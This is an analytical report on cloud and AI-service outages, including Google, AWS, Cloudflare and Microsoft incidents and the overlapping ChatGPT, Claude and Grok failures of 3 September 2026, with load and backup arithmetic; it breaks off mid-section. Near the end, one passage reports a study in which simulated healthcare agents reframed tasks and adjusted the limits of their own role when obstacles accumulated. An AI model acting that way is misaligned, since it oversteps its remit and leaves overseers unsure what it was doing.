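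## Outages of clouds and shared networks, case by case

The reports that cloud companies publish after their largest outages often show, minute by minute, how far a single fault can spread and what stops it, which counts of incidents don't show. The smallest outage below began with one building's power supply, and the largest reached every region of a provider.

### A zone without power

At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed outside a data centre that houses one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) describes a redundant power supply with two feeds from the main utility, a connection to a standby utility, diesel generators, and batteries that last about five minutes while the generators start. The failed cable was feed A, one of the two main feeds, and engineers had already switched off feed B for repairs after a routine test on 14 October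 revealed a problem.

Two controllers should then have started the generators. Both measured the voltage on feed B upstream of the open switch, where the line was still live, so neither started them. The controllers also blocked the staff's attempt to transfer the load by remote command. The batteries began to run out at 7:00, and staff had to connect the standby utility instead. The data halls had power again by 8:20, but the storage machines had stopped abruptly and needed hours of recovery. Most customers had their service back at 13:08, after six hours and eight minutes.

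The second controller added no protection because it ran the same logic as the first. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a software engineer's commentary, counts three failures that had to coincide: the cable, the problem on feed B and the controllers' settings. The wrong setting had presumably been there for a long time, and the repairs kept feed B out of use for days, so only the cable had to fail at the wrong moment. Multiplying three small probabilities would therefore wrongly make the coincidence look almost impossible.

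The other two zones never lost power, but their customers had trouble too. At 7:09 automatic failover began to move work into them and used up their free computing capacity, which caused some customers' own failovers to fail. Parts of the region's control plane also kept calling components in the zone that had lost power and waiting for replies. AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to start some failovers because the notifications were late.

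Apigee X, which manages requests between programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs a quorum of them. Each copy should have been in a different zone, but a scheduling error had put two in the zone that lost power, an arrangement that Microsoft's guide to zones warns against. The affected clusters returned errors for more than seven hours. Customers of Bigtable, a database, who had copies in several zones moved to the surviving ones wherever those had enough capacity, which is what using three zones is supposed to make possible.

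Google found no effect outside the London region. An earlier version of its report lists Vertex AI Prediction, which runs customers' AI models, among the services that degraded.

The outage also kept Dataflow, a data-processing service, from responding to requests to cancel jobs in the affected zone until power returned. An operator who orders a full shutdown while one site has no power therefore has to make sure the order is still pending when the site comes back, or the work there may resume.

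In another Google incident, in Iowa, maintenance disconnected redundant routers together. According to Surfing Complexity, a technician was supposed to upgrade them one at a time over several days, but received the complete list of jobs at once and unplugged every fibre path on the affected devices within 13 minutes, cutting off machines in one zone. Moving regional traffic away from that zone took about 19 minutes, which Google hopes to reduce to five.

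### A region that couldn't start machines

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in software that keeps addresses up to date. Many Amazon services rely on a database called DynamoDB, which they find through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly writes new plans, which list the addresses for the Northern Virginia region. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently in three zones, and shortly before midnight Pacific time two of them interfered with each other:

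1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of those.
3. Enactor A, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B then deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that A had just put into use.

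This left DynamoDB's address record empty, and the Enactors couldn't repair it, so people had to. Amazon runs three Enactors so that updates continue if a zone fails, but this race between two of them couldn't have happened if there had been only one.

Engineers restored the record by 2:25, but customers had problems until 14:20, more than fourteen hours after the start. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and renewing them took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which restored the leases by 5:28. New servers then waited hours for their network settings.

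Some load balancers began using new servers before those settings arrived. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, and automatic failover between zones took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36, which ended the connection errors.

Zones offered little protection because all of them used the same regional database and control plane. The separation between control plane and data plane held much better, and servers that were already running stayed healthy. An AI service could have kept answering if it didn't need DynamoDB and already had enough engines running for the morning's demand. The report names no AI services, but the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity blamed Amazon for Perplexity's outage that day.

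Other regions mostly kept working. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could use them, although changes to and from Virginia arrived late. But customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with one type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia. Amazon's support centre moved to another region as planned but still locked customers out, because its designers had planned for the account system failing to respond but not for it returning incorrect data.

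Some Redshift clusters were still unavailable a day later. Their credentials had expired, and automation tried to replace the machines while Amazon couldn't start new ones. Expiring licences for AI chips would carry the same risk.

The expired leases also made machines harder to stop, because the control plane couldn't change a machine's state until its server had a new lease. For several hours, a customer might have had engines that still answered users but that the customer couldn't switch off through Amazon's control plane. To stop them during such an outage, an operator needs a second path, such as a command to the engine itself.

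### Regions within reach of one war

A single war may damage two cloud regions, even though they are usually too far apart for one fire to reach both. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that drones struck several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. According to Amazon, the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's data centres in the area again some weeks later, and customers had to move their work elsewhere.

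Amazon has a separate region in each of the two countries, so a customer with one copy in each had both within range of the same attacker. Haranas doesn't report which zones failed or for how long, so it's unclear whether zones in one region went down together. That would not be surprising, because zones have to be close to each other to exchange data quickly, and drones that can reach one can probably reach the rest.

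Even an ordinary accident can affect more than its own building. In April 2023 a cooling pipe leaked in a Paris data centre that Google shares with others. The water entered a battery room and led to a fire. Google Cloud (2023) traces the leak to a part of the building that wasn't Google's, says the incident lasted just over 27 hours, and lists both the Paris region and "Global" as affected locations.

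### Layers that every region shares

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 started in Service Control, software that checks requests to Google's cloud against customers' quotas and policies. Google had released a new version on 29 May, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025*. Google released it region by region, the standard precaution, but the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release.

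According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with blank fields then entered the database at about 10:45 Pacific time, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but it had not done the same with the data that triggered the crashes.

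The rest of Google's account appears on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing company. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a "red button" to disable the failing part ready after about 25 minutes and finished rolling it out within 40. Even with the cause known, switching off one function everywhere took half an hour, a rare public measurement of how quickly a large provider can do this. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, but in Iowa the policy database became overloaded. Another customer, Converlens, dates the whole disruption from 10:51 to 18:18, nearly seven and a half hours.

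Again, most of what was already running kept running. Converlens could still reach its servers and databases, and BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that the fault didn't directly affect existing infrastructure. But many of Google's interfaces returned errors, including those for permissions, storage and load balancing. A customer trying to move to another Google region might have needed several of these interfaces.

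The fault also affected people who had no contract with Google. Cloudflare, one of the largest edge networks, kept part of a data store called Workers KV on Google's cloud, and several Cloudflare products depended on that store. A customer who hosted an application at Amazon behind Cloudflare could therefore lose service because of a blank field at Google, much as Ford had predicted in 2012.

Five months later, Cloudflare caused an outage itself. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the company's bot-detection software uses. Cloudflare sends this file to its whole network every few minutes so that it can react quickly to new attacks. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit of 200 entries, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed.

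At first only some parts of the database produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's network, coincidentally went down at the same time. Customers began seeing errors at 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for preventing a repeat, puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the data centres running the models were working.

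The outage also made it harder for customers to route traffic around Cloudflare. The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for human visitors, which was down. Customers who weren't already logged in had to find another way to reroute their traffic.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one when both versions received the same bad file. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but rated every visitor as a bot, which harmed only customers who had chosen to block bots. Running two versions spared some customers completely, but it gave others a fault that looked like normal operation.

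The network failed again on 5 December 2025, affecting 28 per cent of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. In February 2026, Haranas reports, a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 ranges of customers' internet addresses, causing a six-hour outage.

AI companies also have layers that their models share. On 27 February 2026, a bad setting disrupted a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models use. Google Cloud reports that customers of every Gemini model on its cloud had more errors for just under two hours, including those who had paid for reserved capacity. The errors affected the global endpoint and regions in the Americas. Switching to another Gemini model would not have helped, but switching to an endpoint in Europe might have.

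### How rerouting spread a fault at Microsoft

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours, and automatic failover contributed to it twice. The fault was in a network gateway, a worldwide group of servers that receive users' connections and pass them on to email and other office services. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the fault to a change made to these servers in July. Under certain loads, the change caused parts of the software to wait for each other until the server stopped responding. The rollout took several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months. Load tests missed the defect because it was worse on newer machines with many processor cores, and the laboratory mostly tested less powerful machines.

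Three ordinary conditions then coincided. At 1:07 UTC an automatic failover moved the traffic of Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, from another gateway onto this one. Nearly 14 per cent of this gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributes this to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final version, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance. Traffic from North America reached its daily peak in the afternoon, UTC.

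Servers began to fail, and at 16:17 automation sent their users to healthy servers. Those had the same defect and now had more work, so they failed too. The failures spread across the network in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, grouped into regions, with barriers that should stop a failure from crossing between them, but a separate problem had disabled the barriers. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, lists the failed containment as one of three causes, along with the bug and the missing capacity.

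The second gateway helped because Microsoft had built it differently and kept it independent. Teams, the file services and the Office applications moved back to it, and Teams worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online, the email service, was too large to move.

Parts of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, failed because they needed email. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected customers. Claude had its own errors on 13 November, but Surfing Complexity found no published explanation for them.

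### Overload that outlasts its cause

A simple model shows why Microsoft's conditions were harmless separately and disastrous together. Let T be the traffic relative to normal, and f the share of servers that are out of service. Each working server then carries

T / (1 − f)

times its normal share. Suppose that a sound server can handle 1.5 times its normal share and a defective one only 1.2. These limits are invented, as is an increase in traffic of 5 per cent, but the 14 per cent of missing capacity is Microsoft's figure.

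The missing capacity alone raises the load per server to 1 / 0.86, or 1.16. The extra traffic alone raises it to 1.05. Even the defective servers can handle either load. Together, the two raise it to 1.05 / 0.86, or 1.22, and a defective server fails. Its load shifts to the remaining servers, so each failure makes the next more likely. Servers without the defect would have handled the load until 30 per cent of them were out of service.

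Returning to normal is harder than the same formula suggests, because programs retry when they get no answer. If retries double the traffic, T rises to 2.1. Even with every server back and the defect repaired, each server faces 2.1 times its normal share, which exceeds 1.5, so the servers fail again. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a trigger pushes a system into overload and the system's own reactions keep it there after the trigger has gone, so the system can either work or stay collapsed at the same underlying demand.

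Operators can end the overload by admitting less traffic at first. If the gateway in the example accepts 70 per cent of attempts and rejects the rest immediately, the servers can answer the attempts it accepts. Programs that get answers stop retrying, and traffic falls back to a level the servers can handle.

During Microsoft's recovery, servers that returned to service were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic", and the automatic recovery hadn't been built for a collapse on this scale. Engineers had to take large groups of servers, sometimes more than half of a region, out of service, repair them and return them to service at the same time. At Amazon, a queue of leases caused a similar overload for about three hours after DynamoDB had recovered. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard after engineers had replaced the bad file.

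Barriers between regions prevent the first stage of such a collapse, but they can mean turning some users away. For example, a company might have five equal regions, each able to carry 1.2 times its normal load. If one fails and the other four accept all its users, each must carry 1.25 times its normal load, and all four may fail. If each accepts only as much as it can carry, they take on 80 per cent of the failed region's users, and the company turns away 4 per cent of its total traffic. Amazon plans a similar limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

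Rerouting can still be the right response to an outage. ThousandEyes' *Why localized failures go global* reports that on 2 April 2026 a local fault at Microsoft disrupted its office services worldwide for a little over an hour, until rerouting traffic ended the disruption.

Surfing Complexity conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or a part whose main purpose is reliability. Amazon's three Enactors, Microsoft's failover of Teams and the repairs in London all fit this pattern, as do two smaller incidents in the same commentary. At GitHub in September 2026, an emergency database failover left several copies of the database unable to follow the new main copy. At Workday in November, services at the disaster-recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and made their data inconsistent.

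The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A highly reliable system consists largely of parts that exist for reliability, so those parts will appear in most accounts of its failures. The failures they prevent don't lead to public reports. The examples still give operators a reason to test whether failover machinery can cause outages, as well as whether it can recover from them.

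### The costs of diversity

Running different software at each site limits copied faults, as Microsoft's two gateways did for Teams, but it also gives engineers more to understand when something goes wrong. The clearest example from an AI company is Anthropic's account of its faults in August and September 2025. Besides the bad setting and the routing error, there was a fault in the compiler for Google's chips that could make the software choose wrong tokens. The three faults overlapped, and because Claude ran on three makes of chip, they produced different symptoms at different rates on each. Anthropic wrote that the reports it received pointed to no single cause, and some of the faults lasted for weeks.

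A company with one platform would have had fewer places to look for the cause, but the compiler fault and the bad setting would each have affected all of its users or none, depending on which chips it used. Using several platforms seems to make severe faults rarer, and moderate ones more frequent and harder to diagnose. That is a good tradeoff for a company that fears a total outage, but less good for one whose customers mainly complain about wrong answers.

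### The smallest separation that would have helped

For each outage, the table lists the smallest additional separation that would have kept a typical customer running. These are judgements based on the published accounts, since the companies don't classify their outages this way.

| Outage | Length | Smallest helpful separation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, London, October 2026 | 6 hours | Another zone | Spare capacity already running there |
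| Amazon, Virginia, October 2025 | 14.5 hours | Another region | Data already copied, and no login that relies on Virginia |
| Amazon, the Gulf, March 2026 | Repeated after some weeks | Another region | Outside the range of the war |
| Google, June 2025 | Up to 7.5 hours | Another provider | No hidden use of Google's cloud |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | 2 hours | Another region, possibly | Outside the Americas; otherwise another company's model |
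| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours for most traffic | Another edge network | A way to redirect users without Cloudflare's dashboard |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | 24 hours | A second gateway for Teams; another provider for email | Enough room on the second gateway |

Another zone would have been enough in only one of the seven outages. But outages that stay within one zone rarely become famous, so the seven probably underrepresent failures that another zone would have covered.

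The Cloudflare row is an example of components in series, because a second cloud provider behind the same edge network would not have helped that day.

### A second provider, or more regions of the first

Cloud engineers have long disagreed about what to buy after the first region. Some recommend a second provider, while others think several regions of one provider, with frequent tests, are safer.

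The best evidence for using a second provider is Google's outage of June 2025. Google had separate regions and released its code to them one at a time, yet all of them failed within minutes. A customer could have had copies in ten Google regions, tested every week, and still lost access to the same interfaces in each. Microsoft's outage supports the same conclusion, because customers could neither see nor test the barriers that failed. Chu and colleagues also recommend a second provider as backup for AI services in particular.

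There is also good evidence for using a second region of the same provider instead of a second provider. In both October outages, in Virginia and London, another region of the same provider was enough for most purposes. A second region is also far easier to keep consistent with the first, because the same programs, permissions and monitoring work in both. Facebook found hidden dependencies in its drills even though it ran every site and could practise several times a week. Few customers could rehearse a move between two providers that often. Workday's recovery site and the faulty gateways that Pandey and Singh describe show that a backup arrangement can itself cause failures. A second provider may also share a supplier with the first, as Cloudflare did with Google.

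Much of the dispute is about two numbers: how many hours of downtime provider-wide faults cause each year, and how often failover to a second provider works. Suppose that, without failover, a customer would lose 10 hours a year to faults in one region and another 3 to provider-wide faults. With two regions of one provider and a failover that works 95 per cent of the time, the customer loses half an hour to regional faults and 3 hours to provider-wide faults, a total of 3.5 hours. With two providers, it loses 13 hours multiplied by the share of failovers that fail. The second provider is therefore better if its failover works more than 73 per cent of the time. If the added complexity causes an extra hour of downtime a year, the threshold rises to 81 per cent.

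If provider-wide faults cause only half an hour of downtime a year, a system in two regions is down for 1 hour a year. Failover to a second provider has to work more than 90 per cent of the time to beat that. If the added complexity causes an extra hour of downtime, a second provider can't do better even if failover always works. All these inputs are illustrative, and provider-wide outages are too rare for a customer to estimate the resulting downtime from its own experience. A customer can measure how often its own failover works, but one that has never tried to switch has no grounds for assuming even a 73 per cent success rate.

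Live traffic can replace many of these tests. A company that serves some of its users from each provider every day quickly finds out when the software, keys or permissions at one of them stop working. Anthropic's use of several clouds at once is closer to this than to a backup kept for disasters. Daily traffic doesn't test whether one provider can suddenly carry another's share. In London, some failovers failed partly because the neighbouring zones were short of capacity.

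## The overlapping failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026

A business that worries about losing service from an entire AI company can keep a rival's model as a backup, as Chu and colleagues recommend. This works only if the rivals fail at different times. On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. Their makers gave three separate explanations, and no public source has confirmed a common cause.

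### What failed, and when

Most of the times below come from the companies' status pages, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The entry for Gemini and the time OpenAI's incident ended come from Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

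| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Several Claude models begin to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, on phones, on the social network X and in its API |
| 14:43 | Some users lose access to ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14:45 to 15:15 | Outside monitors record failures in the API of Google's Gemini |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:49 | Most Claude models work again, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't |
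| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| 17:07 | Grok is back to normal |

The 15:49 entry comes from *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026). Claude's errors affected its website, its API, the coding tool Claude Code and the office assistant Cowork. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", OpenAI blamed "a routing error", and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis compute centre. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to other companies that use its machines.

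*ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that all three services had an open incident for 93 minutes. That period runs from the start of OpenAI's incident to the end of Claude's, so it includes an hour after OpenAI's fix. The three were clearly failing together for only 34 minutes, though ChatGPT may also have had problems during part of that hour, since Xinhua mentions a second period of elevated errors.

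### What a backup was worth that morning

The next table uses the same times to show how often each backup had its own incident when a customer would have needed it.

| Main service | Backup | Length of main service's incident | Backup also had an open incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 173 minutes | 166 minutes |
| Claude | ChatGPT | 173 minutes | 93 minutes, 34 of them before OpenAI's fix |
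| ChatGPT | Claude | 132 minutes | 93 minutes |
| ChatGPT | Grok | 132 minutes | 132 minutes |

Grok was almost useless as a backup. ChatGPT did better, and OpenAI's models would probably have served businesses that use its API better than the table suggests. Tauschek counts 15 affected components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, but none of the accounts mentions the API. OpenAI's reports on two outages in July list the API among the affected products, so its absence here suggests that it kept working. If it did, a program that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's at 13:23 would have lost only the time it took to switch. Ticong's warning that switching models does little good when several services fail at once would then apply mainly to people using the chat websites.

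Gemini also seems to have stayed up for most of the morning. Users complained about it, but CircleID found no Gemini incident for that day in Google's service history. An early report, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now*, said that Claude's Haiku model seemed unaffected. A customer whose work didn't need a larger model might therefore have been able to switch to Haiku without changing providers.

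### A failure in Memphis

Anthropic rents computing capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, so a failure there could have stopped Grok and part of Claude together. The two should then have failed within minutes of each other, and Claude could have recovered before Memphis did by moving work elsewhere. The timeline fits this explanation, since Claude's errors started seven minutes before Grok's and ended 51 minutes before them. The seven-minute gap is small enough to come from differences in how the two companies log incidents.

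The location fits a shared cause less well. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, so Grok presumably runs at Colossus 2. If so, the fault that stopped Grok must have hit either Colossus 2, where Anthropic also has some capacity, or something both campuses depend on. SpaceXAI gave the location only as "our Memphis compute center" and didn't name the partners it was apologising to. Epoch AI lists Cursor and Reflection as users of Colossus 2 alongside Anthropic, so the apology could in principle have been meant only for those two. WIRED reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside cause for its problems.

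Memphis can't easily explain ChatGPT's failure. None of the accounts places OpenAI's models there, and ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Grok.

The outage revealed a shared dependency within Grok. SpaceXAI's status page lists separate APIs for the eastern and western United States, and both failed. A customer who used one as the backup for the other was apparently still relying on a single substrate.

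### A shared network service

Eighty minutes passed between Claude's first errors and ChatGPT's, and some Claude models recovered well before others. If an edge network or another shared internet service had failed, all three AI services should have gone down at nearly the same moment, along with many unrelated websites, and every Claude model behind the faulty service should have failed in much the same way. Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents when Ars Technica checked their status pages, according to CircleID.

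Microsoft was an early suspect. Schoon's article for 9to5Google noted that complaints about Azure had risen and that all three AI companies use it. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a worldwide disruption that day to Exchange Online and several other Microsoft 365 services, which Microsoft initially linked to authentication and connection failures within Exchange Online. But a fault in an email service is poor evidence of a fault in Azure's servers or network, and people who can't open their email may report Azure as down without knowing which system failed.

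OpenAI's phrase "a routing error" leaves some room for a network cause. Routing can mean the paths between networks, or the rules by which a company assigns requests to its own machines. OpenAI had trouble with both in July:

- On 14 July a change to its own traffic rules sent too many requests to too few machines, and ChatGPT's website failed for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).
- On 23 July failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI (2026) says that the provider's automatic defences against attacks then caused a second wave of trouble, and full recovery took almost seven hours.
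- On 25 July a configuration update introduced routing changes that didn't work with a version of an internal service already in use. That service could no longer fetch user data, OpenAI explains, which broke logins and conversations.

OpenAI mentioned an outside provider in its July report but not in its September statement, which is weak evidence that the September fault was internal.

### Users who switched

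Customers of a failed service may overload its rivals when they switch. Suppose the failed service normally handles c times as much traffic as a surviving one, and a share m of that traffic moves. The survivor's load, relative to normal, becomes

1 + mc

If 30 per cent of a failed service's users switch to a surviving one, the survivor's load rises by 6 per cent when the failed service is one-fifth its size, and by 150 per cent when the failed service is five times its size. The failure of a large service can therefore overload a small one much more easily than the reverse.

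Tauschek raises the possibility that users displaced by one outage overloaded another service on 3 September, but offers no traffic figures. This explains little about the three confirmed outages. Claude and Grok failed too close together for large numbers of people to have moved from one to the other. ChatGPT failed late enough to have received displaced users, but it is probably the largest of the three and so less likely to be overloaded by them. OpenAI also applied its fix while Grok and at least some Claude models were still down, when displaced users would still have been looking for an alternative.

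Gemini's brief trouble is a better candidate for overload by users switching from ChatGPT. Its API failures began about two minutes after ChatGPT's outage and ended about two minutes before OpenAI's fix. Most people can't switch that quickly. Software can, but OpenAI's API, which it would have been switching from, doesn't appear to have failed. The formula suggests that Perplexity should be easier to overload because it is smaller, yet it had no user complaints when Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* appeared. A network fault common to Google and OpenAI would produce the same timing. Minute-by-minute request counts from Google could distinguish the two explanations, because switching users would raise traffic before the failures began, while a network fault would reduce it.

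### How likely is coincidence?

Overlapping incidents at two AI companies are routine. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counts 282 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 80 at OpenAI in a month of 672 hours. If the incidents at each company were independent of those at the other, both would have had incidents open at the same time for about 34 hours that month. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) gives totals of 89 and 45 hours, for an expected overlap of about five hours. These estimates are too high if incidents at the same company overlapped, since IsDown seems to add up their lengths. Most of the incidents were minor, so few people would have noticed the overlaps.

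At February's rate of 23 incidents, averaging three and a half hours each, the chance that an OpenAI incident would overlap the 166 minutes when Claude and Grok were both failing on 3 September is about one in five. If only larger incidents count, at four a month of two hours each, the chance is about one in forty. Such an overlap is unlucky but not extraordinary, especially since Rigsby reports in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages* that ChatGPT had already had an outage that Monday. People also single out a day like this because several services failed together, and they forget the many Claude outages during which ChatGPT worked.

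Coincidence is a much less convincing explanation for the overlap between Claude's and Grok's failures. Anthropic had 16 major incidents in February. At that rate, if we guess that Grok has two a month and assume the timing is random, a Grok incident would begin within seven minutes of a Claude incident about once in eight years. The two companies also rent from the same provider, which apologised to its customers that day.

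The most likely explanation is therefore that a fault in Memphis stopped Grok and part of Claude, and that OpenAI had an unrelated routing error. This is an inference from the timing of the outages and an apology, and a statement from any of the companies could disprove it. If it is right, Claude and Grok became less independent in May 2026, when Anthropic started using Colossus 1, and a β estimated from their 2025 outages no longer applied.

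### Other overlaps

On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity were down together, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). OpenAI had fixed an overnight outage at about 07:21 UTC, but ChatGPT failed again later that morning. Claude was back by 16:10. Perplexity returned at about the same time but still had intermittent outages.

This case fits the overload explanation better than the September outages do. Perplexity attributed its outage to a surge in requests, which is what a small service would experience if ChatGPT's users arrived all at once. Claude's site showed an error in building its pages, which could have had many causes. ChatGPT also displayed a message that it was at capacity, so such a message doesn't prove that the extra users came from a rival. The outages clearly overlapped in time, but it is only plausible that overload spread from one company to another.

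LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reported on 20 April that both services had trouble on the same day again. OpenAI and Anthropic both have incidents so often that failures on the same day, or even in the same hour, are weak evidence of a shared cause.

On 13 November 2026, Microsoft's long outage was still under way, and most requests to the connector that links Claude to Microsoft 365 failed because the connector depends on Microsoft. *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors* (McNeal, 2026) reported at 15:25 UTC that claude.ai, the Claude API, Claude Code and other connectors were also failing. Anthropic treated this as a separate disruption and was still investigating it, so its overlap with Microsoft's outage is unexplained.

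Microsoft's fault was in a gateway for email and office services, and nothing published shows that Claude's models depend on that gateway. Claude's wider errors may have been a coincidence, or the failing connector may have triggered them, for example by leaving many requests waiting for replies. A customer who counted the whole day as one joint failure of Microsoft and Anthropic would overestimate how closely they are linked, although the connector is a real dependency.

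### What the companies would have to publish

To judge in advance of an outage whether two AI services are independent, a customer needs to know at least which hosts and sites serve each model, what share of the model's capacity is at each, and who supplies the edge, network and login services. A list of hosts without the shares would be of limited use. If Claude has 5 per cent of its capacity in Memphis, a customer can probably still use Grok as a backup. If Claude has 40 per cent there and little spare capacity elsewhere, an outage in Memphis could disable both.

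After an outage, customers need to know when the fault began and when the company noticed it. They also need to know where the failing machines were, what share of requests failed for each model, and how much traffic arrived compared with a normal day. The traffic figures could reveal an overload caused by problems at a rival.

OpenAI's report on 23 July gives the times, the type of fault and the reason for the second wave, but it doesn't name the infrastructure provider, so customers can't check whether their backups rely on the same one. OpenAI has marked its page for the September incident "Write-up published". When Tauschek wrote, Anthropic had found the cause of its errors but not disclosed it, and SpaceXAI had published no root cause.

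Companies have reasons to keep such details private, including contracts with suppliers and fear of attack. Ford's proposal of a trusted third party would address some of these concerns. An auditor with both companies' lists could tell a customer that Claude and Grok share a site, and roughly how much each depends on it, without publishing either list. Anthropic could answer the most important question about 3 September without an auditor, by saying whether the machines that failed were in Memphis.

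## How an outage reaches the services that depend on AI

A dependent service is a product, process or organisation that needs an AI system to work normally. Disruption to it can begin later than the provider's outage and last much longer. Claude's errors on 3 September 2026 lasted just under three hours, but a business that relied on Claude to answer its customers then had a morning's worth of questions still to answer.

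### From a failed request to a waiting customer

The mildest failure is an immediate error. The program that called the model shows a message or uses a fallback (a substitute for the AI system), and the rest of the product keeps working. AI companies depend on cloud providers, so a cloud outage can disrupt them in the same way. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, presents a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the disruptions that affected developers and for which a model company gave a cause, 27 per cent began at an upstream cloud company. However, 95 per cent of the model companies' status reports gave no cause.

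A model that doesn't answer at all does more damage, because the calling program waits. The number of requests in progress, L, equals the arrival rate λ times the average time W that each one takes:

L = λW

Suppose an online shop's program can hold 200 requests open at once. Each second, 40 new requests call a model that answers in two seconds, so about 80 are open at any moment. If the model stops replying and the program waits 60 seconds before giving up on each request, it needs room for 2,400. All 200 places fill in about three seconds. The checkout page then stops too, because it uses the same places, even though it never calls the model.

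Giving up after four seconds cuts open requests to 160, which leaves room for the checkout. But if the program tries each request three times, the number rises to 480 and the shop fails again. The usual remedies are to reserve a fixed number of places for model calls and to stop calling for a minute or so after several failures in a row. Both also reduce the repeated requests to the provider, which can keep a cloud service overloaded after the original fault is gone.

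An agent that stops partway through a task may leave undone the step that limits the damage. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes four trading agents whose engine, after a deliberate configuration change, could not execute stop-losses from 13 to 25 August. (A stop-loss closes a position once its losses reach a set level.) During that time, other programs that reconcile the agents' records with the trading venue's closed 30 positions. Those trades happened to help two of the agents, and without them one agent's summed returns change from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7. If the market had moved the other way, the missing stop-losses could have been expensive. The fault was in the engine, not in a language model, but a model outage would also disable any stop-losses that need the agent to be running. A stop-loss order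 already placed with the exchange does not depend on the agent.

If one of an agent's tools fails while the model keeps running, the agent has to decide what to do next. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 120 simulated healthcare runs with two models, in which obstacles accumulated. The agents worked around the obstacles, but they also reframed tasks, adjusted the limits of their own role and tried to coordinate with other people. A nurse who takes over from such an agent has to find out what it was trying to do as well as how far it got.

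### A support desk after four hours

When an outage stops a model, most of its work goes to people, if it goes anywhere. Suppose a company's support desk is open round the clock and receives 600 questions an hour. A model answers 80 per cent of them and passes the other 120 to staff. Fifteen people are on duty and each answers ten questions an hour, so they can handle 150, a quarter more than they normally receive.

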